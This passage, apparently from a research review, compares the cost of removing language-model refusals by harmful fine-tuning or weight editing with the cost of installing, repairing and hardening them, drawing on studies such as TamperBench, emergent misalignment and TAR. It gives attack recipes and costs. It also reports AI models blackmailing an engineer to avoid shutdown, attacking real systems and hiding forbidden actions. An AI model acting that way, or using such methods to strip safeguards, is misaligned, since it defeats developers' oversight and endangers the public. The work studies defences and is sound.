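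The choice of method made little difference either. One of the variants with a prompting trick was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 (full) and 0.81 (low-rank). The other three malicious fine-tuning methods averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. This illustrates the coverage problem, because a developer who blocked any one of these methods would still face five others that work nearly as well.

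Extra data also made little difference. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score only from about 0.63 to about 0.70, so most of the damage came from the first 64 examples.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on two larger models, using 64 harmful examples and 30 trials. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller Qwen model, but under a second attack their scores were almost equal (0.88 and 0.89). These results weakly support elasticity theory's prediction that safety behaviour erodes faster in larger models. The support is weak because a larger model also writes more specific and convincing answers, which raises its score even if it refuses just as often.

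The book passages also did some damage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning. But this is the worst result found in the search, and a company that fine-tunes a model with sensible settings should usually do less damage.

All these scores depend partly on which automated judge assigns them. When Hossain and colleagues scored the same answers with a different judge, the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76. The broad comparisons between models held, but a score such as 0.74 can be interpreted only in relation to the judge that gave it.

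An attacker would also have to pay for the search for fine-tuning settings that work. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper about a defence, puts the computing for a single harmful fine-tuning run at between 1 and 1.83 GPU-hours. Forty runs of that length would take 40 to 73 GPU-hours, or roughly $80 to $150 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, which almost anyone could afford. An attacker who copies published settings can skip most of the search.

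The scores still don't measure the cost of removing safety behaviour, because the number of trials is fixed. *TamperTest*, a related test suite, comes closer by monitoring safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

### Why the tampered model has to stay capable

Hossain and colleagues also reported results without the 10% limit, where the search picks the trial with the highest harmfulness score regardless of what else the training did. For Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning, that trial cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Each question has ten options, so guessing would get 10%. With the limit, the model has to keep an accuracy of at least 53%.

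A model that has lost most of its knowledge can still give confident, detailed instructions that are nonsense. These can get a high harmfulness score because the judge doesn't check whether they would work, but they wouldn't help someone planning a poisoning.

Dropping the constraint would therefore make safety behaviour look easier to remove than it is, since wrecking a model is easier than making it both compliant and competent. It would also hide the success of any defence that works by making general ability collapse.

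The 10% limit is a convention. Relaxing it to 20% raised harmfulness scores, especially for two of the small Qwen models. How much loss of capability an attacker would tolerate depends on their purpose. Someone who wants abusive messages can accept a less capable model than someone who wants help with chemistry.

MMLU-Pro is also only one measure of ability. Across 48 pairings of models and attacks, when the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and one of two coding tests also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research, showed no relation to MMLU-Pro scores. A tampered model could therefore meet the MMLU-Pro constraint and still have lost some of the skills that matter most for biological misuse.

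Small models can look secure because they are less capable. After malicious tampering, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But they refused at similar rates, 12% for the small model and 10% for the large one. Nearly all the difference in score came from the small model's vaguer and less convincing answers.

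### Dangerous knowledge and model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure how much dangerous help a model's refusals are holding back. They multiplied two quantities:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions themselves are harmless, so models seldom refuse them. Compliance is the share of requests that the model answers in a new set of 1,111 openly dangerous ones, 283 about biological weapons. The safety gap is accuracy times compliance after tampering, minus the same product before tampering.

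Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models of five sizes on 51 harmful examples. The table shows the biology results. The accuracy column shows accuracy after tampering, which was always within one percentage point of accuracy before tampering. The last two columns are products of the rounded percentages.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after |
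|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Larger models know more, and removing their refusals makes that knowledge available. The same 51 examples were enough for the smallest model and for one about 400 times its size, and all five runs took fewer than 25 updates. Each update took more computing on larger models, but one machine with eight high-end GPUs could handle even the largest. Four of the five models scored 0.03 or less before tampering, so an evaluation of the released models alone would have shown almost none of the knowledge that tampering made available.

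The main finding, that the gap widens with model size, needs some qualification. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the gap narrows slightly, from 0.53 to 0.49, because the 70-billion-parameter model complied with 18% of the requests even before tampering. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the gap grows between 7 and 72 billion parameters mainly because the larger model refuses more to begin with. The product before tampering falls from 0.32 to 0.18, while the product after tampering hardly changes, at about 0.74 and 0.77.

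The product is also only a rough measure of danger. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would still score 0.25. Nobody checked whether the answers to the dangerous requests were correct. Dombrowski and colleagues say a direct measurement would need realistic weapons questions with expert answers. They know of no such test, and say that publishing one could be a security risk. They add that their measure will overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP.

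Fine-tuning seems to have damaged the models in ways that multiple-choice tests miss. When an automated judge rated answers to simple trivia questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score fell from 0.93 to 0.70 after the harmful training, a relative loss of 25%. If TamperBench's 10% limit applied to this measure, the attack would fail on four of the five Llama models and succeed only on the largest, whose score fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

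But fine-tuning is not the only way to remove the refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues also tried editing the weights directly, without training. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance with the biology requests to 98% and left its trivia score at 0.92. They could not make the edit work on the smallest Qwen model or the largest Llama. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights at all, since they can manipulate its prompts or internal activations at much lower cost. Removing the refusals can therefore cost much less than a fine-tuning run.

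The strangest result in the study is that fine-tuning on safe data also weakened the models' refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on 50 examples in which every answer was labelled "safe" and many were explicit refusals. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's compliance with the biology requests rose from 0% to 74%, about the same as after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. The 405-billion-parameter model's compliance rose from 3% to 60%.

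Training on safe answers weakened the model's refusals here, whereas it should have preserved or strengthened them if removing refusals were simply the reverse of installing them. Refusals did protect GPT-3.5 Turbo in the mixture that Qi and colleagues tried, but those were all replies to harmful requests, whereas this dataset also contained ordinary helpful answers. Gentler training might have done less damage, but the result still suggests that an attacker can sometimes weaken refusals just by disrupting the model, while a developer can't install them that way.

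### Removal with no installation cost beside it

None of these studies measured installation cost, but *Token Buncher* compares harmful fine-tuning with instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to answer requests. It puts harmful fine-tuning at 1 to 1.83 GPU-hours and instruction tuning at 500 to 2,560, and calculates a ratio of between 270 and 1,400 to 1. The comparison is meant to explain why an attacker would modify a finished chat model rather than start from a base model and leave out the safety training. The instruction-tuning figure is not an installation cost as defined here, because most of those hours go on making the model a useful assistant and would be necessary even if nobody cared about refusals.

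TamperBench casts doubt on the ratio even for its intended purpose. Hossain and colleagues tampered with both base and chat models, using the same 1,350 examples. Before tampering, the base models often failed to answer. Of ten outputs checked by hand from the smallest Llama base model, nine just continued the request and one was incoherent. After low-rank harmful fine-tuning, eight of the ten included an actual reply. Across all the malicious attacks, the 8-billion-parameter base model ended up about as harmful as the chat version. So an attacker who starts from a base model may not need hundreds of GPU-hours, at least to get answers to short harmful requests, though a good general assistant would take more.

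The same comparison gives a rough idea of how much resistance ordinary safety training provides. If refusals were an obstacle, a chat model should be less harmful than its base model after identical tampering. This did not happen in the Llama family, which has had substantial safety training. The 8-billion-parameter base and chat models each refused 10% of the time after malicious tampering, and the chat model's answers were slightly more detailed. If safety training made that model any harder to make harmful, the effect was too small for this test to detect.

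The Qwen3 models did show a difference. The version with 4 billion parameters refused 15% of the time, compared with 9% for its base model, and averaged 0.76 instead of 0.84. At 8 billion parameters, the refusal rates were nearly the same (11% and 10%). Hossain and colleagues say only that there "might be some improvement". Qwen's developers have not made the details of their safety training public.

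In these experiments, removing ordinary refusals took a few dozen examples and between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, depending on the size of the model and on whose time is counted. To calculate the ratio of what removal takes to what training takes, someone would have to train a base model to refuse with as few examples and as little money as possible, and record how much of each they used.

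## Experiments on installing and restoring safety behaviour

In 2023, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues came close to running the missing experiment. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, they trained base versions of Meta's first LLaMA models on about 20,000 ordinary instructions. They then repeated the training with some safety examples mixed in, each pairing a dangerous request with a safe reply. A few hundred of these examples, about 3% of the total, made the models much safer without lowering their scores on standard ability tests.

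In the same year, Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta published *Llama 2*, which describes how they trained the chat models that Qi and colleagues would soon break. Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons between pairs of answers, covering helpfulness and safety.

How big the asymmetry looks depends largely on which of these two figures is used. Qi and colleagues removed most refusals with between 10 and 100 examples. Meta's million comparisons outnumber those by at least 10,000 to 1, while a few hundred safety examples outnumber them by about 10 to 1. The smaller ratio is rough, because the two teams used different models, test questions and judges, and neither was looking for an exact minimum. But it compares two attempts to change the same kind of behaviour with few examples, whereas most of Meta's data served other purposes.

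### What the rest of the budget buys

Early in development, Meta's model learned to write safe answers, including refusals, from a few thousand demonstrations. Meta then switched to comparisons to teach it more nuanced safe answers.

Models also need to learn when not to refuse. Bianchi and colleagues found that too much safety data made their models turn down harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's model also refused more harmless but suspicious-looking requests as Meta added safety data, eventually turning down about a quarter of the test set. To fix this, developers need examples of both harmless and harmful requests close to the boundary between them, which take more care to write than obvious cases.

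Later developers have put resources into the same things. Zhang and colleagues summarise what four companies have disclosed about their safety training. For Llama 3.1, Meta combined helpful, safe and borderline examples, then trained further on borderline requests and on requests designed to get past refusals. Zhipu AI put deliberately tricky questions to GLM-4 and had people annotate the harmful answers. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text as well as its later training data. Mistral AI says little about how it made its 7-billion-parameter model safe.

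The models' starting scores differ accordingly. Of 1,900 dangerous questions, Gemma 2 answered 2% unsafely, GLM-4 25%, Llama 3.1 35% and Mistral 53%. "Dangerous" here covers requests for legal, financial and health advice as well as for malware. The companies haven't published their safety data, so outsiders can't tell which part of the spending caused the differences.

### Breaking and repairing the same models

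Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of breaking and repairing so far, using these four models, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They took 390 dangerous questions in 13 categories from earlier research, used ChatGPT to produce a harmful answer and a refusal for each, and tried six fine-tuning methods. Four train a model to imitate example answers. The other two use pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Of these two, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses only the comparison, and the other combines it with imitation.

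Their measure is the share of the 1,900 test questions that a model answers unsafely, as decided by a majority vote of three automated judges. On a sample of 200 answers, the judges agreed with human labels 84% of the time. Unlike the harmfulness score, this measure does not depend on how specific or useful an answer is.

The table shows the results for all 390 examples. The last column comes from an additional test in which Zhang and colleagues changed all of a model's weights.

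| Model | Before | Low-rank imitation | Combined method | Imitation, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

For three of the models, the better safety training made hardly any difference after tampering. GLM-4 started at less than half of Mistral's score, but the two models scored about the same afterwards.

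Gemma 2 is the exception. None of the four imitation methods got its score above 0.11, and DPO reached only 0.23, but the combined method took it from the safest of the four models to the least safe in that column. Zhang and colleagues describe Gemma 2 as resisting every method but that one. This is true of their six main methods, but changing all the weights also raised its score to 0.51, so part of the resistance was to low-rank fine-tuning, which takes less compute. Gemma 2's safety training could still be removed, but attackers had to choose their method more carefully and perhaps spend more on computing.

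The experiments also varied the amount of attack data, from 1 to 30 examples per category. With low-rank imitation, one example per category (13 in total) sharply raised the share of unsafe responses in every model except Gemma 2, and the effect levelled off at about 65 examples in total. Preference training with DPO was largely ineffective at every amount.

Low-rank imitation also reduced general ability somewhat. With the full 390 examples, the average score on four ability tests fell by 11% for both Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, so neither attack would count by a strict reading of the 10% capability constraint. But much of Llama's drop came from answers in the wrong format, which made up more than a fifth of its answers on a reading test, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell by only 7%. The combined method stayed within the constraint for all four models. It left three of them within 2%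 of their original averages and lowered Mistral's by about 5%.

To repair the broken versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, Zhang and colleagues tried all six methods on each. They drew their repair data from two public collections of human preferences, in samples of 950 and 500 examples.

DPO repaired Llama 3.1 best in most cases, but it worked less well on versions broken by low-rank imitation, and it reduced the model's ability somewhat. The larger sample worked much better than the smaller one. With 500 examples, the four imitation methods lowered the unsafe share by no more than 0.20 on the versions of Llama that imitation had seriously broken. Some repairs did real harm. In one case, the attack had raised Llama's unsafe share from 0.35 to 0.52, and the repair cut its average ability score from 77.5 to 55.8.

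Repairing a model that was intact or only partly broken could also make it less safe. This happened with several versions of Gemma 2 that had withstood the attack, and occasionally with the versions of Llama 3.1 that the attack had damaged least. Dombrowski and colleagues similarly saw training on "safe" examples weaken refusals. A company that repairs every model it downloads, without first testing whether the model needs it, could make some of them less safe.

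### Thirteen examples against 950

Zhang and colleagues report a "mechanism asymmetry between attack and defense", meaning that the method that was best at breaking models was not the best at repairing them. The phrase does not mean that breaking models takes fewer resources than defending them.

They attribute this to the data. In the attack data, the rejected answers are all much the same stock refusal, and each preferred answer is a specific piece of harmful text. Imitation works well on such a clear pattern. In the public preference data, the preferred answer only has to be more benign than the rejected one and may not be a refusal. A model that imitates these answers learns their wording but may miss what makes them safer, whereas DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers.

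The study's numbers support the popular reading less than they seem to. Thirteen examples broke a model and 950 only partly repaired it, a ratio of 73 to 1. The 13 came from a search over different amounts, so it estimates the least an attacker needs. But Zhang and colleagues never tried repairing with fewer than several hundred examples, so the least a defender needs is unknown, and 50 might have done nearly as well as 950.

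Other features of the design also favoured the attacker. The test questions covered ten of the attack data's 13 categories, while the repair data used different categories. The attackers had examples assembled for the purpose, but the defenders had only general-purpose ones. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately, because a company that picks up a suspect model won't know what data someone used to break it. The defender's disadvantage is real, but it comes from a lack of information, so it is little evidence of whether safe behaviour is inherently harder to train.

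Zhang and colleagues removed most of these differences in one experiment. They repaired Llama 3.1 with the attack data itself, swapping the preferred and rejected answers, so that both sides had the same questions, number of examples and method. This repaired the model better than any other dataset they tried, including the sample of 950. Most of the apparent gap between breaking and repairing therefore seems to close when the data match, but some of it remained, and the model did not return exactly to where it had started.

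The methods also differ modestly in computing time. DPO, the best repair method, took the longest of the six, and the combined method took only slightly longer than imitation. Neither takes much computing for small models and a few hundred examples.

Zhang and colleagues then broke and repaired Llama 3.1 five times in a row, using the combined method each time. With the 950 examples, attacks and repairs both became slightly less effective each round, and the model's general ability declined modestly. With the 500 examples, the attacks had more effect than the repairs. The first repair lowered the unsafe share only from 0.74 to 0.63, and over later rounds the share settled at about 0.77, where neither attacks nor repairs changed it much.

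This doesn't fit well with the work of Huang and colleagues, which implies that a model should become easier to break each time someone breaks and repairs it. If it did, the same 390 examples should have had at least as much effect in the fifth round as in the first. The two findings may be compatible, since Huang and colleagues looked at the speed of relearning and Zhang and colleagues at the result of a fixed amount of training. Each round of low-rank training also adds new changes on top of the old ones, and what remains from earlier rounds may interfere with both breaking and repairing the model.

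### Narrow training that spreads

Removing refusals is only one way to break a model's alignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Nothing in the data concerned ethics or violence. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

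The intent behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The result also differs from ordinary refusal removal, because the fine-tuned model sometimes acted maliciously but still refused most openly harmful requests.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that a few hundred benign examples were enough to restore the behaviour of an emergently misaligned model. The repair took perhaps one-twentieth as much data as the damage.

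This ratio needs as much caution as the attacker's 73 to 1. The 6,000 examples may not be the minimum, although Betley and colleagues found weaker effects when they used fewer distinct examples for the same amount of training. More importantly, the benign examples only had to restore good behaviour, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o extensively and the insecure code had disturbed that training without erasing it.

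Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activation inside the model associated with a "toxic persona", the kind of character who says harmful things in fiction and online. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how misaligned the model was. If much of the misbehaviour depends on this one pattern, that would explain both why narrow training can cause such broad misbehaviour and why so little training reverses it.

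Whether alignment is easier to break or to repair depends on the kind of alignment. A handful of examples causes most of the damage to refusals, and careless repair often restores them only partly. Emergent misalignment, however, appears easier to repair than to cause. The models in both cases had already been through a developer's full safety training, so neither case gives a clean estimate of what it takes to install safety behaviour.

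### Restoring safety by arithmetic

A damaged model can sometimes be repaired without retraining it. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) presents a way to copy safety behaviour from one model to another by adding and subtracting weights. The method is designed for companies whose model became less safe when they fine-tuned it for a specialised job, such as programming or medicine.

The method begins by breaking a safe model. Wu and colleagues take an aligned model with the same architecture as the specialised one, fine-tune it on harmful examples, and record how its weights changed. Reversing that change gives a "safety vector":

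Δ = θ(aligned) − θ(broken)

where θ stands for all of a model's weights. They then add a scaled version of it to each layer of the specialised model:

θ(repaired) = θ(specialised) + α × e^(−s) × Δ

The factor α keeps the safety vector from overwhelming the specialised training. It is proportional to the size of the changes that specialisation made, divided by the size of the safety vector. In each layer, s measures how far the two sets of changes overlap. A layer with no overlap has an s of 0 and receives the safety vector at full strength, which falls to about 14% when s is 2.

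Ordinary fine-tuning changes many things, so the difference between the two models reflects more than safety. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by using a linear approximation of the model around its starting weights when they train it to be broken. The resulting difference interferes less with other skills.

The method was tested on three specialised models based on Llama 3 8B. The programming model gave unsafe answers to 80.2% of harmful requests, the mathematics model to 47.1% and the medical model to 8.3%, compared with 3.0% for Meta's chat version. Adding the safety vector reduced these rates to 4.6%, 1.8% and 0.9%. A variant that changes only one type of layer reduced them further, to 1.9%, 0.6% and 0.2%, and the medical model's score on medical questions barely changed (0.737 before, 0.738 after).

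Cruder versions of the idea can fail badly. A method that adds a safety vector without these adjustments worked on the programming model but raised the medical model's unsafe rate from 8.3% to 23.3%. Another cut the mathematics model's performance score from 0.597 to 0.030 and left it less safe than before. The arithmetic takes little computing, but a company would still have to test every model it repaired.

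To get the vector, someone has to break one aligned model per architecture, which costs about as much as any other harmful fine-tuning run. They can then reuse it on every specialised model of that architecture for almost nothing. Companies sometimes build specialised models straight from a base model, and in those cases the vector may install safety behaviour the model never had, at a marginal cost close to zero. This low cost depends on Meta having already paid to align the model from which the vector comes, just as an attacker depends on Meta having paid for pretraining.

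EnchTable also supports the view that installing and removing safety are closely related changes. The vector that makes a specialised model safer is the reverse of the one that made an aligned model harmful. Anyone who has the weights and the vector can subtract it again, so the method helps people who want a safe model but doesn't prevent others from removing the safety behaviour.

### How far installed behaviour reaches

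A model can meet a threshold on a test of harmful requests and still behave badly elsewhere. Installation cost is defined in terms of a test score, so a cheap way of reaching that score may not produce the behaviour the developer wanted.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of this. It addresses a problem Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where the model acted on its own with tools, it sometimes did something seriously wrong to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's safety training at the time was almost entirely conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this gap was largely responsible, and that in situations the training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.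 The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
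| Similar scenarios in which the model does not take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the model reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of correct behaviour, in scenarios very like the test, removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Examples in which the model also explained its reasons removed most of it. In the most efficient dataset, a person rather than the model faces the dilemma, and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of this data did as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios imitating the test.

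The advice data also improved the model's behaviour on a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out measures. They consider such training risky because it stops the test from revealing a problem that remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

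Kutasov and colleagues finished the advice examples by having a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When they left that step out, misaligned actions rose from about 1% to 19%, nearly as high as with no training. This is the most telling result for comparing attack and defence, because it shows that 3 million tokens can be plenty or almost useless, depending on their quality. Quality seems to matter much less for attack data, since a few dozen ordinary harmful examples were enough in the removal experiments.

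The difficulty of choosing training data may be the strongest case for a real asymmetry between installing and removing safety behaviour. To install good judgement, a developer has to find data from which a model will generalise correctly to situations the developer hasn't thought of, and most of the obvious choices don't produce that generalisation. An attacker who only wants compliance can use obvious data. But this again compares a demanding goal with an easy one, and the comparison would look different if the attacker wanted a model that reliably pursued an elaborate harmful aim in unfamiliar situations.

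Developers can use other training material besides examples of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents discussing the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The gain lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers. That is encouraging for developers with several more stages of training to complete, but the rewards were for harmlessness, so the later training pushed in the same direction. The result doesn't show whether the gain would survive an attacker's attempt to train it away.

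A model's earlier training can change what it learns from safety data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of rules, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. The cost of installing safety behaviour in one base model might therefore not apply to another.

Anthropic's more recent experience is mixed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These models came from companies with very large safety budgets. Nobody yet knows the cost of installing good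 behaviour that holds in every situation, because nobody has done it.

### What a single fix costs

Fixing one known problem is a much smaller job, and some figures are available for the compute it takes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten common failings out of small open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failings included deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get past refusals. Each candidate fix had about 30 minutes of training on one high-end GPU. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that clearly lowered the model's score on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

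For all ten failings, the agents found a fix that worked on a test they had never seen. The fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. The fixes reduced the failings but did not eliminate them.

Half an hour on one GPU costs about $1, assuming a price of $2 an hour. Finding a good method costs more. Five agents worked on each failing for up to 48 hours at roughly $4 an hour each, or at most $960 per failing. Testing about 150 methods would add around $150 of computing. Excluding the work of building the tests, developing a fix might therefore cost about $1,000, and applying it to another small model costs about $1.

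*Token Buncher* estimates that a harmful fine-tuning run takes one to two GPU-hours. An attacker's search over 40 settings costs perhaps $80 to $150. On these figures, a single training run costs about the same for attacker and defender, but the defender's search costs around ten times as much. The comparison is inexact because the defender is reducing a specific failing, while the attacker is removing refusals in general. The gap could narrow as agents get cheaper. Chen and colleagues pay human researchers $150 an hour, and the agents' best methods beat the best human proposals on all seven failings for which there were human proposals, though the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

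These figures are for behaviour that nobody then tried to remove. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as Anthropic notes.

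## How models are hardened against tampering

The refusals in these experiments came from safety training that nobody had designed to survive tampering. Since about 2023, researchers have been developing ways to harden models against it. They have mostly reported good results, but many did not hold up when other researchers tested the same methods.

### Two strategies and four templates

The fifteen methods that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed follow two strategies. Twelve rely mainly on anchoring, which is meant to stop harmful training from progressing. The other three rely mainly on self-destruction, which lets the training progress but ruins the model's general ability in the process.

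Nearly all of these methods work by changing the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a model with weights θ, three basic losses matter:

- L_align(θ), the alignment loss, is high when the model complies with harmful requests or handles harmless ones badly.
- L_c(θ), the capability loss, is high when the model does badly on ordinary tasks.
- L_h(θ), the harmful loss, is high when the model is bad at predicting compliant answers to harmful requests. An attacker's fine-tuning tries to lower it.

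Zloczower and colleagues found that the fifteen methods reduce to four templates. D_h is a set of harmful examples, and D_c is a set of harmless ones. α, β and λ are weights the developer chooses to balance the terms.

Some methods look for weights that stay safe when something disturbs them:

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ × L_c(θ)

Here δ is a limited change to the weights or activations, and Δ is the set of changes the model should withstand. Training lowers the alignment loss under the worst change in that set. Vaccine, a 2024 method, disturbs the model's activations while training it to refuse, in the hope that the refusals will survive fine-tuning.

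Other methods try to remove harmful information from the model:

L_align(θ) − β × L_h(θ) + α × R_purge(θ; D_h)

The minus sign rewards the model for predicting harmful answers badly. R_purge penalizes any useful structure left in the model's activations when it processes harmful examples. RepNoise, also from 2024, pushes those activations towards random noise.

Look-ahead methods simulate an attack during training:

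L_align(θ) + λ × R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

θ′ is the model's weights after the simulated attack, and R penalises properties the developer does not want the attacked model to have. A method that follows this template is a form of anchoring if R penalises the attacked model for complying with harmful requests, and a form of self-destruction if R penalises it for still being capable.

The remaining template ties harmful gains directly to general losses, with no simulated attack:

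L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

L_couple is low when training on harmful examples would make the model worse at harmless tasks. One method, SDD, achieves this through its training data, which pairs harmful requests with fluent but unrelated harmless text. An attacker then has to train the model out of giving these responses, which should damage its general ability to follow instructions.

Each formula limits the attacker differently. Δ is limited in size and SimAttack in length, while the purge and the coupling apply to the model as released.

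### TAR: training against simulated attacks

The best-known look-ahead method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its developers applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their main experiments they tried to withhold specialist knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and in a smaller one they tried to preserve refusals. For biosecurity, the training works as follows:

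1. The developers install an ordinary safeguard. They train the model until its activations on hazardous text line up with fixed random vectors, while it continues to predict ordinary text normally.
2. They simulate an attack, fine-tuning the model for 64 updates, in most cases on hazardous text. This is the inner loop.
3. At intervals along the attack, they test the attacked weights on hazardous text that the attack did not use. They calculate which change to those weights would have made the attack less successful.
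4. They go back to the weights from before the attack and apply that change, together with a correction that protects general ability. This is the outer update.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have made 750 outer updates.

The whole procedure minimises

λ_TR × (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, measured after the attack. L_retain is measured on the model before the attack, and it rises if the model predicts ordinary text less well or if its activations on that text drift from their values after step 1. The two λs set the balance between resistance and ability.

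In step 3, TAR treats the attack as if it added a fixed amount to the weights, so a correction that helps the attacked model can be applied directly to the original. It uses this approximation because working out exactly how a change in the starting weights would affect the model 64 updates later would take far too much computing.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier approach aimed to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When TAR tried this, the model learned to raise the loss for only the first few updates of an attack, after which it came back down. TAR got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that even after an attack the model gives every possible next token about the same probability when it reads hazardous biology. In one test, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 updates, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability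 of less than one in a thousand. The same attack recovered the knowledge from a model with an older safeguard in fewer than 20 updates.

For the main tests, the developers used 26 attacks in the biosecurity setting and 24 in each of the other two. By default, an attack lasted 500 updates, about eight times as long as the simulated attacks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the multiple-choice WMDP test, where random guessing would score 25%. General knowledge is the score on the remaining subjects of another multiple-choice test, MMLU.

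| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, no defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

In biosecurity, attacks on four other safeguards brought the average back to between 61.3% and 66.0%, so TAR was a large improvement. But the cost of removing a safeguard depends on the cheapest attack that works, which an average over 26 attacks doesn't measure. TAR was less reliable against low-rank fine-tuning and against some training speeds that the simulations had not covered. Only two of the 26 attacks used low-rank fine-tuning, though it is one of the cheapest and most common ways to modify a model.

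Another result suggests that TAR protects mainly against attacks its developers thought of. One kind of two-stage attack defeated early versions, restoring accuracy to 58.7%. When the developers added a short version of that attack to the simulations, accuracy after the full attack fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They present this as evidence that they can patch weaknesses as they find them, although they can do this only before release.

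Lengthening the simulated attack also helped. With each increase, from 8 updates up to 64, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer, so a developer can gain some extra resistance by using more computing power.

The developers later corrected two mistakes. Their ordinary text had contained a lot of hazardous material, which left the first version of the model open to certain prompts. A bug had also made the tests present data in orders already used in training. After both corrections, the protection was consistent for 500 updates, but by 1,000 updates it varied with the order of the data.

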